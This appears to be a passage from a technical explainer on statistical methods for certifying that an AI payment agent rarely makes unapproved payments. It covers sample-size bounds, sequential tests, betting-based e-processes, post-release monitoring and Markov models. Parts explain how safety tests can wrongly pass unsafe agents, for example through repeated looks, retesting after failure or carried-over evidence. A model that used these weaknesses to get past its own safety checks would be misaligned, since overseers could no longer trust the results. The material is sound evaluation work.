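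Another common method uses Hoeffding's inequality, which statistical model checking also knows as the Okamoto bound. It gives the number of runs needed to estimate p to within ε, with a chance of error of at most δ:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of one percentage point at 95% confidence, the formula gives 18,445 runs. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) reports that the exact method needs at most 9,701 runs for an interval of the same width.

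Hoeffding's bound requires more runs than necessary for safety claims because it doesn't take into account that p is small. The result of a run varies most at p = 50%, where its standard deviation is 0.5. At p = 1% the standard deviation is about 0.1, so the observed rate gets close to p in far fewer runs. The formula does not contain p, so it always gives enough runs to cover the worst case. If the company used the one-sided version to show that p is at most 1%, it would need 14,979 clean runs, 50 times as many as the clean-record bound requires. At a threshold of 0.1%, it would need 500 times as many as the clean-record bound.

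Reijsbergen and colleagues show the same effect at higher thresholds. They compared how many runs different tests need to detect a difference of 2.5 percentage points from the threshold, with both error rates at 5%. A test based on Hoeffding's inequality needed 9,587 runs whether the threshold was 50% or 20%. A test based on the normal approximation needed 4,199 runs at 50% and 2,785 at 20%.

### Intervals that fail near zero

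The normal approximation treats the observed violation rate as if it followed a bell curve. The textbook version, called the Wald interval, is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of runs. If the test finds no violations, p̂ is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, this would mean that the agent never violates the specification, even if the test consisted of a single run.

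The Wald interval fails in most tests of agents that rarely break a rule. If the true violation rate is 0.1%, 74% of 299-run tests find no violations, and the Wald interval excludes the true rate in all of them. A 95% interval therefore contains the true rate at most 26% of the time. *NetArena* (2025), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, uses the Wald formula for its safety rates. The formula is more accurate when a large test finds many violations.

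Budde and colleagues call a method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as claimed, whatever that value is. Several refinements of the Wald interval, including the Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals, reach the claimed rate only on average over all values of p, so they can fall short of it for a particular agent. For example, the one-sided 95% Wilson limit falls to 1% after 268 clean runs, but an agent that violates the specification in 1% of runs has a 6.8% chance of completing 268 runs without a violation, which is more than the 5% that the limit should allow. Bhardwaj proves the guarantee of the AgentAssay framework for Clopper–Pearson intervals but uses Wilson intervals in practice, so the proof does not strictly cover the tool's verdicts.

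Established model checkers have similar faults. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of 11 statistical model checking tools. Eight could estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs, but three of those (FIG, PRISM and SBIP) used unsound methods. Ten could keep sampling until they reached a requested precision, but only Plasma Lab and SBIP did so with a proven method, and both used the Okamoto bound, which requires more runs than necessary. MultiVeStA, the checker used to analyse a simulated population with one language-model member, was among the eight that sampled to a requested precision without a proven method.

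The same weakness appears when testers estimate an average loss instead of a probability. In one experiment, Budde and colleagues used a model in which a rare outcome accounted for much of the average. The 95% intervals calculated from 500 runs using the normal approximation contained the true average only about 39% of the time. A company that estimates its average loss from unapproved payments could have the same problem if a few very large payments account for most of the loss.

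Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval for estimating probabilities and advise against using the Okamoto bound for this. If the user asks for a certain precision, the tool should calculate the number of runs in advance, or use a first batch to get a rough estimate and then calculate how many more runs are needed.

### Many rules and many versions

Suppose the company has 20 safety rules, each with a threshold of 1%, and checks all of them on the same runs. If it deploys the agent only when every rule passes, it can test each rule at α = 5% without correcting for multiple tests. An agent that breaks a rule more than 1% of the time has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that rule, so it has at most a 5% chance of being deployed.

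The false rejection rate does need attention, because the agent can now fail on any of 20 rules. For two requirements, Legay and Viswanathan allow each test half of the total false rejection rate, so with 20 rules each test would get a twentieth. If the test stays at 299 runs, an agent that breaks each rule in 0.1% of runs, independently of the other rules, has only a 0.25% chance of finishing with no violations.

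False assurance becomes a problem when the company reports on each rule separately and relies on whichever claims pass. If the agent breaks all 20 rules slightly more than 1% of the time, again independently, at least one rule passes with a probability of 64%. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing α by the number of rules. Each rule then gets α = 0.25%, and the clean-record bound gives

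n ≥ ln 0.0025 / ln 0.99 = 596.1

The company needs 597 runs, and it can claim that violations are rare only for the rules that no run violated. The chance of any false claim is at most 20 × 0.25% = 5%, even if violations of different rules tend to occur together. Splitting the 5% across 20 rules takes only twice as many runs as testing one rule. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) uses the same correction to certify two error rates of a language model that may decline to answer, splitting the permitted 10% chance of error equally between them.

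The same problem arises when developers change an agent that failed and test it again. If its violation rate stays just above the threshold, it has about a 5% chance of passing each time, so after 14 attempts it is more likely than not to have passed at least once.

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) studies this problem for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Testers had to show, at 99% confidence, that the software's probability of failure was at most 1 in 1,000 per demand, which takes 4,603 demands without a failure. Statistically, 6,636 demands with one failure would have supported the same claim. But a regulator would not accept software with a known fault, so any failure meant a repair and a new test. One proposal was to repeat the original test as if the software were new.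 Littlewood and Wright objected that this ignores the first failure, which is evidence that the software may be less reliable.

Under their alternative, one failure raises the total number of demands needed to 6,635, counted from the beginning. If the software fails on demand 1,000, the repaired version must complete another 5,635 without failure. If it fails on the last demand of the first test, the repaired version needs only 2,033 more. The rule assumes that a repair does not introduce a new and worse fault, which is harder to assume for a language-model agent because a change to its instructions can affect its behaviour on unrelated invoices. The company could instead treat each version as a new agent and divide α among the versions it is prepared to test. With five versions, each would need 459 clean runs.

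### What prior evidence does to a clean record

To calculate the probability that a particular agent is safe, the tester needs a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of p was before the test. The tester then uses Bayes' theorem to combine the prior with the results.

The usual choice is a Beta(a, b) distribution, because k violations in n runs simply turn it into Beta(a + k, b + n − k). With a = b = 1, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start. After n clean runs, the probability that p is at most θ is

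1 − (1 − θ)^(n + 1)

A uniform prior gives almost the same result as the clean-record bound. After 298 clean runs, there is a 95% probability that the violation rate is below 1%, and Littlewood and Wright prove that this prior always requires exactly one run fewer than the classical calculation. It also gives the chance of a violation in the next run after n clean runs as 1/(n + 2), which is 1 in 12 after ten clean runs and 1 in 301 after 299.

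The close agreement comes from that particular prior. The table shows how likely it is that the payment agent has a violation probability of at most 0.1%, before and after the same 299 clean runs, under three priors:

| Prior | Probability before the test | Probability after 299 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| All values of p equally likely: Beta(1, 1) | 0.1% | 26% |
| Values near 0 and 1 more likely: Beta(½, ½) | 2% | 56% |
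| Equivalent to 2,695 earlier clean runs: Beta(1, 2696) | 93.3% | 95.0% |

The first two priors are both standard ways to express ignorance, yet they lead to very different results. The third reaches 95%, but almost all of that comes from the prior itself.

People who disagree about the prior can still agree on how much the results should change their odds. An agent with p = 0.1% has a 74% chance of completing 299 clean runs, and one with p = 1% has a 5% chance, so a clean record multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by 15. Kaur uses this kind of ratio to show how little a benchmark reveals about rare harms. A clean result on 520 prompts reduces the odds of a 0.1% harm rate, compared with 0.05%, by only 23%. For a given number of runs, a clean record is weaker evidence against a lower rate than against a higher one.

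### The case against relying on testing alone

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot establish the failure rates required of the most critical software. For civil aircraft, the most often quoted requirement was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that this requirement is not absurd, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

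With a prior meant to express ignorance, software that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failing. It therefore has a one-half chance of running for as long again. An even chance of a billion hours without failure requires first observing a billion hours without failure, which is about 114,000 years.

A stronger prior shortens the test, but then most of the final confidence comes from the prior. In one of their examples, an observer wants to conclude that software has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000. With one prior that allows this conclusion, the observer must put the chance at 45.8% before any testing, and the 1,000 hours raise it to 50%.

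Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

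They also examined two ways around the problem. The first is to record how the failure rate drops as programmers fix bugs, then extrapolate. For one experimental program, the extrapolated failure rate reached the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would have taken 340,000 years.

The second is redundancy. If three separately written programs vote on every output, the system fails only when at least two are wrong together. Multiplying their individual failure rates gives a tiny probability of this, but the calculation is valid only if the programs fail independently. An experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs found far more shared failures than independence predicts. Testing cannot confirm independence at the required level either. Butler and Finelli give an example in which shared failures are hundreds of times more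 frequent than independence implies, yet 100 years of testing would probably not reveal one. The same problem arises when a second language model checks a payment agent's payments. If each fails in one case in 1,000, both fail together in one case in a million only if the second model is no more likely to fail on the cases where the agent fails.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

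### How far cheaper tests and prior evidence help

The 1993 figures depend on how long a test takes. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. A payment agent is closer to that case than to a flight computer, because the company can run many copies on simulated invoices. With 1,000 copies and five minutes per run, 3 million runs would take about ten days. The obstacle would be the cost, which is at least $15 million for every new version of the agent.

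Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back at the debate and denied that they had ever proposed a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. But they argued that as the number of runs grows, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test environment and the program that judges the results are completely trustworthy. For the payment agent, a clean record of 3 million runs would be little evidence that violations are rare if the monitor had misread one kind of approval.

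Prior evidence can reduce the number of runs needed much further. Suppose the company places a small, fixed program between the agent and the bank that blocks any payment above $1,000 without a matching approval. The company has built eight similar programs, and none has let a forbidden payment through. Littlewood and Strigini apply a formula to development methods that gives the next attempt an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success after n successes in n attempts, which is 90% here. The company can then start with a 90% belief that the new program is perfect, which would make p = 0 for the whole system.

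It now wants to be 95% sure that p is at most one in a million. The number of clean runs needed depends on what it believes about the other 10%:

- If a faulty program could have any violation probability from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood, two clean runs are enough.
- If a faulty program would let through a forbidden payment in one run in 1,000, it takes 747.
- If a faulty program would do so in one run in 100,000, it takes about 75,000.

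All three figures are far below 3 million. But eight faultless programs give no evidence of how often a faulty one fails, so the company has little basis for choosing among the three. Littlewood and Strigini also doubted the 90%, because nobody has a good way to measure how similar a new program is to earlier ones.

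## Can testing stop early without spoiling the result?

Testing can stop early if the limits for passing and failing allow for repeated looks at the results. A company that checks the limits of a fixed-size test after every run passes too many unsafe agents, because those limits are set for a single look at the end. Wald's sequential test allows for repeated looks when the choice is between two violation probabilities, and on average it needs fewer runs than a comparable fixed-size test. Newer methods, which treat evidence as winnings from a bet, let the tester stop at any time and for any reason, and they also suit monitoring after release.

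### Why repeated looks pass unsafe agents

A tester can stop early to fail an agent without spoiling the result. In the 299-run test that allows no violations, an agent fails at its first violation. Stopping there gives an unsafe agent no extra chance to pass, because later runs can't change the result. An agent with p = 5% fails after 20 runs on average.

Stopping early to pass an agent is different. Suppose the company recalculates the 95% upper limit on the violation probability after every run and passes the agent as soon as the limit is at or below 1%. That can happen after 299 runs with no violations, 473 with one, 628 with two or 773 with three. An agent whose violation probability is exactly 1% gets another chance at each point:

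| Runs completed | Chance that the agent has passed by then |
|---|---|
| 299 | 5.0% |
| 473 | 7.6% |
| 628 | 9.3% |
| 773 | 10.7% |

Each look on its own has at most a 5% chance of passing this agent, but the company acts on any favourable look. Statisticians call this optional stopping because the decision to stop depends on the results so far.

If the company is willing to keep adding runs indefinitely, the agent is certain to pass eventually. Reijsbergen and colleagues explain this informally. The number of violations in n runs drifts from its expected value by an amount that grows with √n. The limits of a fixed-size test lie at a roughly constant multiple of √n from the expected value, so the number of violations eventually crosses them if the runs never stop. A test that allows unlimited checks of the results needs limits that widen faster than √n. They must also widen more slowly than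 n, or the test will never detect small differences from the threshold.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, avoided the problem by comparing two specific probabilities. For a safety rule, one is the threshold θ, which represents an unsafe agent, and the other is a lower value, p₀, which represents a clearly safe one. After each run, the tester calculates how much better p₀ explains the results than θ does. With k violations in n runs, the logarithm of this likelihood ratio is

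Λ = k ln(p₀/θ) + (n − k) ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − θ))

Λ starts at zero. A clean run raises it slightly, and a violation lowers it a lot. The tester then applies three rules:

- If Λ ≥ ln((1 − β)/α), the agent passes.
- If Λ ≤ ln(β/(1 − α)), the agent fails.
- Otherwise, the test continues with another run.

Every series of results that leads to a pass is at least (1 − β)/α times as likely under p₀ as under θ. So an agent at θ is at most α/(1 − β) times as likely to pass as an agent at p₀, however often the tester looks. The same argument in reverse limits false rejections.

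With both error rates set at 5%, α/(1 − β) is 5.26%, slightly above the intended 5%. Wald accepted this excess to keep the boundaries simple. A tester who needs a strict guarantee can raise the passing boundary to ln(1/α).

### The payment agent under Wald's test

Suppose the company compares θ = 1% with p₀ = 0.1% and sets both error rates at 5%. The boundaries are ln 19 and −ln 19, or about ±2.944. Each clean run adds ln(0.999/0.99), or 0.00905, and each violation subtracts ln 10, or 2.303. With no violations, the agent therefore passes after 326 runs. Each violation adds about 254 to the number of clean runs needed.

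| Violations so far | Clean runs needed to pass | When the latest violation fails the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 326 | – |
| 1 | 580 | never |
| 2 | 835 | if it comes before the 184th clean run |
| 3 | 1,089 | if it comes before the 438th clean run |

The agent fails if it commits two violations in the first 185 runs; a single violation is not enough. The table contains the whole test, so the company can follow it without calculating any logarithms.

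Wald also gave an approximation for the average length of the test. It divides the average value of Λ at the end by the average change in Λ per run:

E[n] ≈ [P(pass) ln((1 − β)/α) + P(fail) ln(β/(1 − α))] / [p ln(p₀/θ) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − θ))]

At p = 1%, Λ falls by an average of 0.0141 per run and the formula gives 188 runs. At p = 0.1%, it rises by 0.0067 per run and the formula gives 393. Both figures are too low, because the approximation assumes that Λ stops exactly on a boundary. Here a single violation moves it by 2.3, often well past the lower boundary. Counting every possible path gives higher averages:

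| Test | Average runs if p = 1% | Average runs if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential, by Wald's approximation | 188 | 393 |
| Sequential, by exact calculation | 247 | 415 |
| Up to 628 runs, failing at the third violation | 294 | 624 |

The test in the last row is the shortest fixed plan that keeps both error rates within 5%. For a safe agent, the sequential test saves about a third of the runs, or roughly $1,000 to $3,100 at Bhardwaj's prices. It saves less for an unsafe agent because the fixed plan can also stop early to fail the agent. The sequential test's true error rates are about 5.1% for false assurance and 2.3% for false rejection.

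The clean-record test is still the quickest way to pass a flawless agent, at 299 runs compared with 326. But it fails 26% of agents with p = 0.1%.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any test with error rates no higher than those of Wald's test needs at least as many runs on average, both when p = θ and when p = p₀. The theorem assumes independent runs with a constant violation probability. It doesn't cover other values of p, and it concerns only the average number of runs, so a single test can still take many more runs than average.

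### When the true probability lies in the gap

The payment agent's violation probability, p, may be neither 0.1% nor 1%. An agent with p above 1% is less likely to pass than one at 1%, and an agent with p below 0.1% is less likely to fail than one at 0.1%, so the error rates still hold as upper limits. Between 0.1% and 1%, neither error rate applies. At p = 0.39%, the effects of clean runs and violations on Λ cancel on average, so Λ has no tendency to rise or fall. The test then takes about 530 runs on average, and the agent passes about 56% of the time. At p = 0.5%, it passes 38% of the time.

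These agents all meet the 1% requirement, so the company's only risk is rejecting an acceptable agent. If the gap extended to both sides of the threshold, as in Younes and Simmons's version, the company could also pass an unsafe agent. Reijsbergen and colleagues simulated such a case, with a threshold of 50% and a true probability 0.1 percentage points away. When the gap was much wider than that, about half the verdicts were wrong.

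A narrower gap requires more runs. In another of their simulations, the threshold was 50% and the true probability 60%. When the gap extended 10 percentage points to each side of the threshold, the sequential test took 37 runs on average and the fixed-size version needed 64. The sequential test's average rose to 371 runs when the gap extended one point to each side, and to about 3,670 when it extended a tenth of a point.

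Wald's test has no maximum length, although it is certain to end eventually. The company can set a maximum and refuse any agent whose test is still undecided at that point. This can't raise the false assurance rate, but it rejects more safe agents.

### Sequential testing of agent updates

Bhardwaj's AgentAssay uses Wald's test to check whether an update has made an agent worse at its task. The test compares an acceptable success rate with a lower one. α limits false alarms, and β limits missed declines.

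Bhardwaj's worked example uses success rates of 90% and 80%, with α = 5% and β = 10%. He reports that the sequential test takes 52 runs on average if the agent is still at 90% and 34 if it has dropped to 80%, compared with 109 for a fixed-size test. Wald's approximation divides the average final distance of Λ from zero by the size of the average step. This gives about 54 runs in both cases (1.99/0.0367 at 90% and 2.38/0.0444 at 80%). The sequential test therefore saves about half the runs whether or not the agent has got worse, rather than the 69% Bhardwaj reports for the worse agent.

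Bhardwaj also tested ten combinations of a language model with an online-shopping, customer-support or programming scenario, repeating each check 25 times. A fixed-size check used 100 runs and cost $0.287 on average. The sequential check used 22 runs and cost $0.064, which is 78% less.

However, every run in this experiment succeeded. The sequential test always stops at the same point when there are no failures, so the number of runs did not vary. The experiment therefore measured how many runs it takes to check an agent whose success rate is unchanged, but could not show whether the shorter check would detect a decline. A third method compared summaries of each run, such as which tools the agent used and how long its output was, and detected changes in behaviour in 86% of checks. These changes were not declines in the success rate, which the other two checks measured and which stayed at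 100%.

AgentAssay can also carry evidence over from an earlier version of the agent, so that Λ doesn't start at zero. This is risky for a safety claim. If the payment agent's last version completed 200 clean runs and the company credits them to the new version, the new version passes after 126 more. If the update has raised the violation probability to 1%, the new version has about a 32% chance of passing instead of 5%. Bhardwaj recognises that misleading earlier evidence weakens the error guarantee, and limits the damage by keeping the amount carried over small.

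### Evidence as winnings from a bet

Wald's test requires the tester to continue until the results cross one of its boundaries, and then stop. But the tester may run out of money before that point, or a manager may ask for more evidence after it. E-processes let the tester stop early or continue in these cases, and they can be understood as a betting game.

A sceptic claims that the payment agent breaks its rule in at least 1% of runs. The tester starts with $1 of play money and, before each run, bets some of it that the run will be clean. The odds would be fair if the violation rate were exactly 1%, so a stake of $1 returns about $1.01 after a clean run and nothing after a violation. If the sceptic is right, no bet has an expected profit. Large winnings are therefore evidence that the sceptic is wrong.

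By Ville's inequality, if the sceptic is right, the chance that the tester's money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. Suppose the tester stops betting once the money reaches $20. If the chance of getting there were greater than 1 in 20, the tester would end with more than the starting $1 on average, which is impossible when no bet has an expected profit. This limit applies however long the game lasts, so the tester can check the money after every run and reject the sceptic's claim at 95% confidence as soon as it reaches $20.

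The money is an e-process, a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis that stays valid whenever the tester looks at it or stops. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) explains how to build one from e-values. An e-value is a quantity that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. Here, each run's e-value is the factor by which the money changes. The tester multiplies these factors together and may choose each stake based on all earlier runs.

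If the tester always stakes a share s of the money, a clean run multiplies it by 1 + s/99 and a violation multiplies it by 1 − s. The choice of s determines how much a violation costs:

| Share staked on each run | Clean runs needed to reach $20 | Money left after a violation | Extra clean runs to make up for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | none | impossible |
| 90% | 332 | 10% | about 254 |
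| 50% | 595 | 50% | about 138 |

Staking everything reproduces the clean-record test, which ends at the first violation. Staking 90% reproduces Wald's likelihood ratio for 0.1% against 1%. The bet needs 332 clean runs, compared with 326 for Wald's test, because its target is 20 instead of 19. Brannath and Fischer point out that a likelihood ratio used this way is Wald's test without one of its two boundaries. For the payment agent, the missing boundary is the one for failing. The bet can show that the agent is safe but not that it is unsafe, so the company also needs a maximum number of runs or a second bet in the opposite direction.

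The tester doesn't have to know the best stake in advance. If the tester divides the $1 equally among the three strategies in the table, the total is also an e-process. The total reaches $20 after 345 clean runs, and one violation doesn't reduce it to zero.

### Continuing or changing a test

Suppose the testing budget runs out when the tester has $12 in the betting game. This isn't enough for 95% confidence, but another team can later continue the same game from $12 and keep the guarantee on the error rate. Brannath and Fischer call this optional continuation. Extending a fixed-size test after seeing its result doesn't preserve that guarantee.

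Medical researchers have had their own solution for more than 30 years in adaptive clinical trials, whose design they can change partway through. Brannath and Fischer show that these designs are mathematically equivalent to tests based on e-values. But trial designers usually try to use the whole permitted error rate, while people who use e-values usually leave some of it unused so that they are free to continue testing.

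The method used in trials also works for the payment agent. Suppose the company's plan requires 299 runs without a violation, and the first 200 have been clean. An agent with p = 1% would have a 37% chance of getting through the other 99 without a violation. The company can replace those 99 runs with any plan that gives such an agent at most the same chance of passing, such as 214 more runs with one violation allowed. The false assurance rate for the whole test remains below 5%.

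Once the agent has violated the rule, it can't pass under the original plan, so that plan has no remaining chance of wrongly passing an unsafe agent. A new plan must not add any, so the company can't turn a failed 299-run test into a pass by extending it.

### Limits that hold at every moment

A confidence sequence gives a new interval for the violation probability after every run. With 95% confidence, all the intervals contain the true value, however long the test continues. An ordinary 95% interval gives that level of confidence only if the number of runs is chosen in advance.

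The tester can build a confidence sequence by playing a separate game against every possible value of p. After each run, the interval contains the values against which the tester's money has never reached $20. This interval is wider than one designed for a fixed number of runs. For 3 violations in 1,000 runs, the Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.06% to 0.87%, while a confidence sequence built from bets spread over all alternative rates, with more money on those near 0 and 1, gives about 0.01% to 1.4%. But the company can publish the interval every day and act on it at any time.

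*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) uses a confidence sequence to decide whether a language model should answer a particular question. The system generates answers one at a time, and an automatic checker labels each as valid or invalid. If the upper confidence limit on the rate of invalid answers falls to the permitted level, the system generates one more answer and gives it to the user. If the lower confidence limit rises above that level, or neither has happened after 40 answers, the system declines to answer. The guarantee assumes that the answers are independent, which they may not be if the system reuses stored results or generates answers with very little randomness.

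Mohandas tested this with the model Llama 3.3 70B and permitted up to 40% of answers to be invalid:

| Questions | Share approved | Share rejected | Average answers generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 0% | 9.3 |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 14.7 |
| Hard, such as questions about future events | 0% | 100% | 6.1 |

The checker found no invalid answers among those given to users. But two of the averages are impossible under the published rule. Its formula can't approve a question in fewer than 17 answers, even if all are valid, or reject one in fewer than seven, even if all are invalid. Its limits also narrow slightly too quickly to hold over unlimited sampling, although this makes little difference within 40 answers. The division into easy and hard questions is plausible, but the reported speed is not evidence for the method as described.

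The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, so it would also be a poor choice for rare violations. It would need about 32,300 clean runs to show that p is at most 1%, while the bet divided among three strategies needs 345.

### Monitoring after release

After release, the company sees new runs every day and has no natural stopping point. A confidence sequence can track the violation probability p, provided a monitor checks the runs and p stays constant. To raise an alarm, the company can test the opposite claim, that p is at most 1%, by betting on violations. Reaching $20 is then evidence that the agent has become unsafe.

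Suppose the company chooses stakes that suit a violation probability of 5%. Each violation multiplies the money by 5, and each clean run multiplies it by 0.96. If the agent has p = 5% from release, the alarm comes after about 90 runs on average. But if it first completes 1,000 runs at p = 0.1%, the clean runs reduce the money to almost nothing. When p then jumps to 5%, the alarm typically takes more than 1,000 further runs.

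The company can fix this by starting new bets regularly, so that one is always recent. Each new bet could raise a false alarm, so the company must divide the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm among them. The later bets get smaller shares and need more than $20 to raise an alarm.

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) uses repeated bets of this kind in a robot controller. The robot steers around obstacles with an imperfect model of its own motion, so it keeps a safety margin to cover the model's errors. One large margin is known to be safe, but it slows the robot down. While the robot moves, the controller tests a set of smaller margins. For each one, it bets against the claim that the errors are too likely to exceed that margin. It switches to the smallest margin that has passed and that it can still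 justify using.

In a simple example with a permitted risk of 10%, a step within the margin multiplies the money by 1.05 and a step beyond it multiplies the money by 0.55. Reaching $20 then takes 62 steps in a row within the margin. The steps need not be independent or equally risky. The claim under test is that the risk, given everything that has happened so far, is at least 10% at every step.

This flexibility weakens the conclusion. Rejecting the claim shows only that the risk was below 10% at some unidentified step, and it may be above 10% now. In Trakas and colleagues' simulation of daily losses on a stock, one loss limit passed its test on day 725, but the probability of exceeding it later rose back above the permitted 5%.

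The controller therefore relies on a certificate only while a known limit on how fast the risk can rise guarantees that the risk is still within the permitted level. It also starts new tests at regular intervals. The first test gets about half of the total permitted error and the second about 13%. Later shares shrink fast enough that the sum never exceeds the total.

Trakas and colleagues tested the controller in a simulated maze with a permitted risk of 30%. Two existing methods, which control only the long-run average, let the risk exceed 30% at some point in 99.5% and 65.5% of trials. The new controller never did so in the settings they report.

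The time saved depended on the quality of the bound. In one setting, a crude bound left the average margin at 97% of the maximum, and the robot took 54.4 seconds, as long as with the full margin. A more detailed bound, which accounted for the shapes of nearby obstacles, cut the average margin to 52% of the maximum and the time to 51.3 seconds. The payment company has no comparable bound on how fast its agent's violation probability can rise, because an update to the language model could change that probability overnight.

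## What does an explicit model of the system add?

With an explicit model, the company can calculate the violation probability instead of estimating it. It can do this from any point in a run, and it can also find the worst result that a user or attacker could cause. But the results apply to the model, not directly to the agent. For language-model agents, the model's states and probabilities usually come from sampled runs, so the results still contain sampling error.

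### A Markov chain for the payment agent

The simplest such model is a discrete-time Markov chain. It has a finite set of states, a starting state, and a probability of moving from each state to each other state in one step. The probabilities out of any state add up to 1, and labels mark the states that count as violations. The next state depends only on the current one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* explains that, for an AI agent, a state can record the progress of the task, the agent's memory and its past tool calls, and the moves between states are the agent's actions.

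Suppose every test invoice is above $1,000 and the payment agent has five states. Each step in the "waiting" state is an hour without an answer from the manager.

| Current state | Next state |
|---|---|
| read (the agent has read the invoice) | waiting 99.9%, violated 0.1% |
| waiting (it has asked for approval) | approved 49.8%, waiting 50%, violated 0.2% |
| approved | closed 100% |
| closed (it has paid with approval) | closed 100% |
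| violated (it has paid without approval) | violated 100% |

Let x(s) be the probability of ever reaching "violated" from state s. Then x(violated) is 1. The states "approved" and "closed" have no path to "violated", so their values are 0. For every other state, x is the average of the values of the next states, weighted by their probabilities:

x(waiting) = 0.002 × 1 + 0.498 × 0 + 0.5 × x(waiting)

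x(read) = 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × x(waiting)

The first equation gives x(waiting) = 0.002/0.5 = 0.4%. The second gives x(read) = 0.4996%, which is the agent's violation probability, p. Larger chains have more equations, but a model checker such as PRISM or Storm solves them the same way.

Counting visits gives the same answer. If Q is the matrix of transition probabilities among the states that a run eventually leaves, the matrix (I − Q)⁻¹ gives the average number of visits to each. The payment agent spends an average of 1.998 steps in "waiting", with a 0.2% chance of a violation at each, and one step in "read", with a 0.1% chance. The total probability of a violation is therefore 1.998 × 0.2% + 0.1% = 0.4996%.

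### Calculating and sampling the same number

The company could instead simulate the chain and count violations. On average, 1,000 simulated runs would contain five violations. If they contain exactly five, the estimate is 0.5% and the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.16% to 1.16%, so the company could not yet conclude that p is below 1%. Estimating p to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 1.9 million runs, whereas solving the equations gives p to any desired precision.

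They also answer questions that are awkward for sampling:

- **Starting from any state.** An agent that is already waiting has a 0.4% chance of breaking the rule. The equations give this value along the way, with no extra runs from that point.
- **Unlimited time.** The 0.4996% covers waits of any length. A simulation has to stop somewhere, and the chance of a violation within the first three steps is only 0.40%.
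- **Impossible events.** In this model, no violation can follow an approval. If the company watched 1,000 approved payments without a violation, it could claim only that the rate is at most about 0.3%.
- **Changes to one part.** If managers answered faster, so that only 20% of waiting hours passed without an answer, p would fall to 0.35%. The company can calculate this without running the agent again.

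These answers all depend on the numbers in the table. If the 0.2% comes from two violations in 1,000 observed hours of waiting, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.72%. Even if every other number is exact, p could then plausibly be between 0.15% and 1.54%.

### When there are too many states

The main obstacle to exact calculation is that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of interacting components and variables (Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez, 2013, *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes*). If the payment agent handles ten invoices at once, each in one of five states, the combined system has about 9.8 million states. With 20 invoices, it has about 95 trillion.

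If the invoices don't affect each other, the company can solve the five-state chain once and use the result to calculate the chance of at least one violation among 20 invoices, which is 9.5%. But if all 20 wait for the same busy manager, the chance that the manager answers one depends on the others, so the company can't calculate the combined risk this way.

Sampling avoids the problem because a simulation creates only the states it visits. A clean-record test at a 1% threshold needs 299 runs whether the system has five states or 95 trillion, although each run may take longer. The runs are also independent, so testers can split them across many computers. For these reasons, testers often sample even when they have a complete model.

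### Choices without probabilities

A Markov chain needs a probability for every transition, including those that depend on what other people do. Suppose a supplier can send messages pressing the agent to pay at once. Nobody knows how often a particular supplier will send such messages, and an attacker would choose when to send them.

A Markov decision process leaves such choices open. Each state has one or more options, and each option has its own probabilities for the next state. A Markov chain is the special case with exactly one option in every state. A rule for choosing among the options is called a scheduler, policy or adversary, depending on the author.

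In the payment model, the supplier now has two options during each hour of waiting. If the supplier stays silent, the chance of a violation in that hour is 0.2%, as before. If the supplier presses for payment, it is 3%, the chance of approval is 47%, and the agent otherwise keeps waiting. To find the worst case, the model checker uses the larger value at each choice:

x(waiting) = max(0.002 + 0.5 × x(waiting), 0.03 + 0.5 × x(waiting))

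The solution is 6%, which makes p 6.1%. Using the smaller value gives the best case, 0.50%. An ordinary test gives neither of these reliably, because someone has to program the simulated supplier:

| Behaviour of the simulated supplier | Violation probability |
|---|---|
| Never presses | 0.50% |
| Presses in 1% of hours | 0.56% |
| Tosses a coin every hour | 3.3% |
| Presses every hour | 6.1% |

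With enough runs, a company that tests with the second supplier will probably conclude that its agent meets the 1% requirement. More runs would bring the estimate closer to 0.56%, not to 6.1%. By choosing a test distribution, the company has also fixed how the supplier behaves, but the results don't show this.

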